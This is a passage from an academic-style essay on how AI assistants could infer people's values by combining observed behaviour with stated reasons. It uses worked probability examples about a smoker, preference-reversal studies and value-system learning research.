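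Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's assessments of their own values vary with their past and with how they are asked. In 1948, for example, the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. About 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters.

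This is a strong objection to taking any single answer as final. It is a weaker objection to the rule of trusting *considered* answers, because the second group had a reason to think about fairness that the first group may have overlooked. But the rule doesn't specify how much consideration is enough, and an earlier question about spies might have pushed the answers back down. A person's past raises the same difficulty. If Ruth had grown up among contented smokers, she might sincerely call smoking a pleasure instead of a weakness, as she does now. It therefore seems better to treat considered reasons as fallible evidence and estimate how often they are wrong.

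### Combining the two

Jeon and colleagues provide a way to use behaviour and stated reasons together, which they call *reward-rational choice*. They treat almost anything a person does as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. To use behaviour as evidence, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option means for how the robot acts. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so she presumably prefers it standing still to what it was about to do. Someone who says "Do not go into the water" could have said "Do not move", so the robot should not respond by standing still, although that would literally comply.

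Because every kind of behaviour has the same form, a system can combine them. If the person's reward function is $r$, the probability of a set of observations $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_i r(c_i)}}{\sum_{c} e^{\beta_i r(c)}}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of whatever option $c$ stands for, and each sum runs over the options available at that point. This is the formula for noisy rationality, multiplied over all the observations. Each source of evidence has its own reliability, $\beta_i$, so a system can trust a person's careful instructions more than her hasty corrections, or the reverse.

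We can apply the same idea to Ruth, with invented figures. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that she values not smoking. It then sees her smoke. Someone who values not smoking would do this with probability 0.6, because of present bias, and someone who values smoking would do it with probability 0.9. Ruth then says that she wants to stop for her children's sake. Someone who values not smoking would say this with probability 0.9, and someone who values smoking with probability 0.3. The probability that she values not smoking is now

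$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.27}{0.405} \approx 0.67$$

| What the assistant takes into account | Probability that Ruth values not smoking |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| She smokes | 0.40 |
| She smokes and says she wants to stop | 0.67 |
| The same, if people who value smoking would say so with probability 0.8 | 0.43 |

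In the last row, nearly everybody says they want to stop, whatever they value, so the statement is almost worthless and her smoking dominates.

The error model for her actions matters too. With two options, the formula for noisy rationality never gives the worse option a probability above 0.5, so it cannot produce the 0.6 used here. If a cigarette is worth −2 to Ruth, as we assumed earlier, a noisily rational person would smoke it only 12% of the time. An assistant that used 0.12 instead of 0.6 would put the probability that she values not smoking at about 0.28, even after hearing her reason. Giving each source its own $\beta$ is therefore not enough when one source's errors are systematic.

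It is also hard to find out how often people who value smoking say they want to quit. In the American survey mentioned earlier, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit. Suppose that 90% of smokers who value not smoking say this. The survey result would fit a population in which 40% of smokers value not smoking and 57% of those who value smoking say they want to quit. It would fit equally well if two-thirds valued not smoking and only 30% of the others said they wanted to quit. A smoker who says she wants to quit has a 51% chance of valuing not smoking in the first population and an 86% chance in the second. A larger survey would not help to choose between them. Comparing anonymous answers with answers given to a doctor might, but only if we assume that people are more honest when they are anonymous.

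Jeon and colleagues also show how a system can decide what to ask for next by estimating which kind of answer would most reduce its uncertainty. In their simulations, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons between two options were most useful later, for fine adjustment. They add that a person's choice of how to give feedback is also informative, since someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. By the same logic, Ruth reveals more by mentioning her children unprompted than by agreeing when her doctor mentions them. However, they warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

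### When the evidence is not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the observations are independent given the person's values. This means that if we already knew what Ruth valued, learning that she had just smoked would not help us predict what she would say next. The observations often fail this condition. For example, Ruth may feel guilty after smoking in front of her children, and the guilt may lead her to say she wants to stop.

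A wish to look respectable can also affect both what people do and what they say. *A Model of Justification* (2020) describes a person who has stable preferences but fears that some are unjustifiable, so he restricts himself to choices that good and reasonable people would make. When such people disagree, he picks the option he secretly prefers. If Anna bought her panels partly because she could defend the purchase, and then defended it, the purchase and the defence are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The paper suggests people may reveal more of their true preferences when they choose anonymously or when somebody else carries out the choice.

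Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose the assistant sees Ruth smoke on ten occasions and hears her reason once. If it treats all ten as independent, it multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9 each time, and the probability that she values not smoking falls to about 5%. But if all ten cigarettes come from one addiction, the later ones add little evidence beyond the first. Unless its designers correct for this, a system that records thousands of actions and a few statements will in practice ignore the statements.

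Sometimes a conflict between two measures is only noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines experiments in which people either choose between two lotteries or state how much each is worth to them. It refers to an "apparent" inconsistency when the share of people who choose the safer lottery differs from the share who value it more highly. Suppose 70% of people really prefer the safer lottery, and they make mistakes 5% of the time when choosing and 20% of the time when stating a value. Then 68% will choose it but only 62% will value it more highly, even though their preferences are the same in both tasks. Random errors of this sort can't turn a majority into a minority, so if most people chose one lottery but most valued the other more highly, we would need another explanation.

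### Rules for resolving conflicts

Because the probabilities are hard to estimate, a designer might prefer a simple rule for which evidence takes priority when behaviour and stated reasons really conflict.

One such rule is to *trust choices made in advance*. It works for Ruth, who mostly decides against cigarettes a day ahead, but less well for childbirth. In 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported that women tended to want to avoid anaesthesia about a month before giving birth, that many changed their minds during active labour, and that a month after the birth they again tended to prefer avoiding it. Under this rule, a hospital would hold a woman to her first answer, although she gave it before she knew what the pain would be like.

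In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain why choices alone cannot settle such a case. Some may argue that the earlier choice is the better guide because it is free of whatever causes lapses of self-control, and others that people appreciate a benefit properly only when it is in front of them. Asking the person which of her choices should count does not settle the matter, because she would have to answer either in advance or in the moment, and the dispute is about which of those to trust. Her answer would also be another choice, and a further choice about that answer could contradict it.

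The rule of *trusting regret that lasts* uses what people say to interpret what they do. *Normative assumptions* treats regret as one of the main reasons people see themselves as having certain aims and failing to pursue them. Regret about a decision is more informative than regret about a result. Someone who says "I knew it was wrong when I did it" is describing a mistake, whereas someone who is sorry she didn't buy the winning lottery ticket probably isn't. Ruth has regretted her smoking for years, so the rule gives the right answer about her. But it gives the wrong answer about Huckleberry Finn, because he feels he did wrong by protecting Jim. It also fails for anyone who has adapted to a bad situation and regrets nothing.

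A designer could also *trust statements that people risk or give up something to make*. Ruth's contract to lose 500 euros if she smokes is much better evidence than a remark to her doctor that she wants to quit. But the contract shows only that she wanted something enough to risk the money. An executive who makes a large donation in front of his colleagues may want their good opinion. 500 euros also means less to him than to Ruth. Statements that involve no sacrifice can be good evidence too. The young husbands in Riyadh gave up nothing when they told researchers privately that women should be allowed to work, and their answers were better evidence than what they did in public.

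Bernheim and Rangel would rather *discard choices made under known error*. They first keep every choice and look for what is consistent. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Ruth can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing. With the packet in front of her, she prefers the cigarette to the gum and the gum to nothing. A day ahead, she prefers the gum to nothing and nothing to the cigarette. She never chooses nothing when she could have gum, so gum is unambiguously better for her than nothing. Her choices conflict on whether the cigarette is better or worse than either.

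To settle more of these comparisons, an observer can remove choices in which the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before crossing the road, and some are injured or killed by traffic from the right, but nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Evidence of misunderstanding can come from brain research, a simple test of knowledge, or what the person says. Even if Anna's stated reason reveals nothing about her values, it can reveal a false belief. If she explains that she set the thermostat to 25 degrees to warm the house faster, the assistant can disregard that choice and keep the others.

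This rule seems the safest, because it overrides a choice only when there is evidence of a specific error, but it leaves many conflicts unresolved. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive substances eventually disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward when the user sees familiar cues, so choices made near those cues should not count. That might cover many smokers. But Ruth forecasts the harm correctly and gives it little weight when she has the packet in her hand. The rule doesn't settle her case, because the observer is still trying to find out whether that is an error.

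Finally, a system can *leave the conflict open and ask* the person about it. Liscio and colleagues developed this approach with data from a 2020 Dutch consultation on energy policy. In it, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave at least one written reason. A conflict arises if, for example, someone supports a policy that the system associates with sustainability but mentions only economic efficiency in her reasons. She can then correct the system if it inferred her values wrongly, or reconsider her choice or explain it further if she was inconsistent.

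Because people will answer only a limited number of questions, the system starts with those whose choices and reasons differ most. Addressing the conflicts brought its estimates closer to those of human evaluators, but this way of selecting people was not substantially better than standard methods. The researchers also simulated the questions using existing labels, so the participants had no chance to reconsider. In real use, asking might change people's views as well as clarify them. Asking would also help little with Anna's father, who says only "you just do" about visiting his friend every Thursday.

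### From one value to others

A system that had correctly worked out Ruth's attitude to smoking would still meet situations in which it had never seen her act or heard her speak. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem. To solve it, he starts by observing that people can often predict each other's values without such evidence. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which he presumably cares about.

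De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a system should infer that she wants to avoid flu, not that she enjoys being vaccinated. An ordinary utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and being well, but not that she values the first for the sake of the second. He suggests calculating the value of an outcome $o$ as

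$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what it is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference that the person thinks $o$ makes to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The impact is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. If she dislikes needles and the injection itself is worth −0.5 to her, being vaccinated is worth 1.5. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact is zero and the injection is worth only −0.5. A system that had recorded vaccination as something she likes would still offer her one.

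Reasons fit well into this scheme because they often describe the links directly. If Ruth wants to stop smoking for her children's sake, her assistant can infer that she would probably also value a smoke alarm in their bedroom. If she wanted to stop to save money, the assistant could not infer this. But an observer who sees only that Miriam got vaccinated has to guess her reason, since her employer might have required it. Any error about a basic value will also spread to everything the system derives from it.

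The method also requires information about the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it is nearly harmless. The system could help him smoke, as he now wants, or refuse because he would not want to smoke if he knew more. Telling him about the risk seems better than either, and the system would also learn whether his wish to smoke depended on that belief.

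### Learning how much each value counts

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines judgements and behaviour in two steps. The system first learns what each value means in practice from comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much. It then infers from a particular person's behaviour how much weight she gives to each value.

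In their example, a driver cares about efficiency twice as much as sustainability. A congested route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though the city route is more efficient. Someone who inferred her priorities from this one trip could easily conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

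The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters weighed professional caution against saving as many people as possible, and the system recovered their weights almost exactly. In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The system learned to choose the same routes as the drivers, and agreed with them on at least 95% of comparisons between random pairs of routes. But it did not always recover their weights:

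| Driver's real weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Weights the system inferred | Agreement on pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

These are good results under very favourable conditions. The system inferred the weights from the simulated people's complete policies rather than from a sample of their behaviour. These people all agreed on what each value meant and always acted on their values, apart from some randomness in the firefighters' choices. The system would take Ruth's cigarettes as a direct expression of her values. A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extends the approach to groups by sorting people with similar priorities into clusters, but it also uses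 artificial test cases.

The errors in the drivers' inferred weights arose because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different priorities lead to the same routes. The first driver in the table doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the system gives it some weight. This error matters only when the faster route uses more fuel. If a new route used 4 fewer units of fuel but took 1 more unit of time, the system would score it at $0.15 \times 4 - 0.45 \times 1 = 0.15$ and recommend it, although its score under her own weights would be −0.67. More trips on the old roads would not reveal the mistake, but she could correct it by telling the system that she doesn't care how much fuel she uses.
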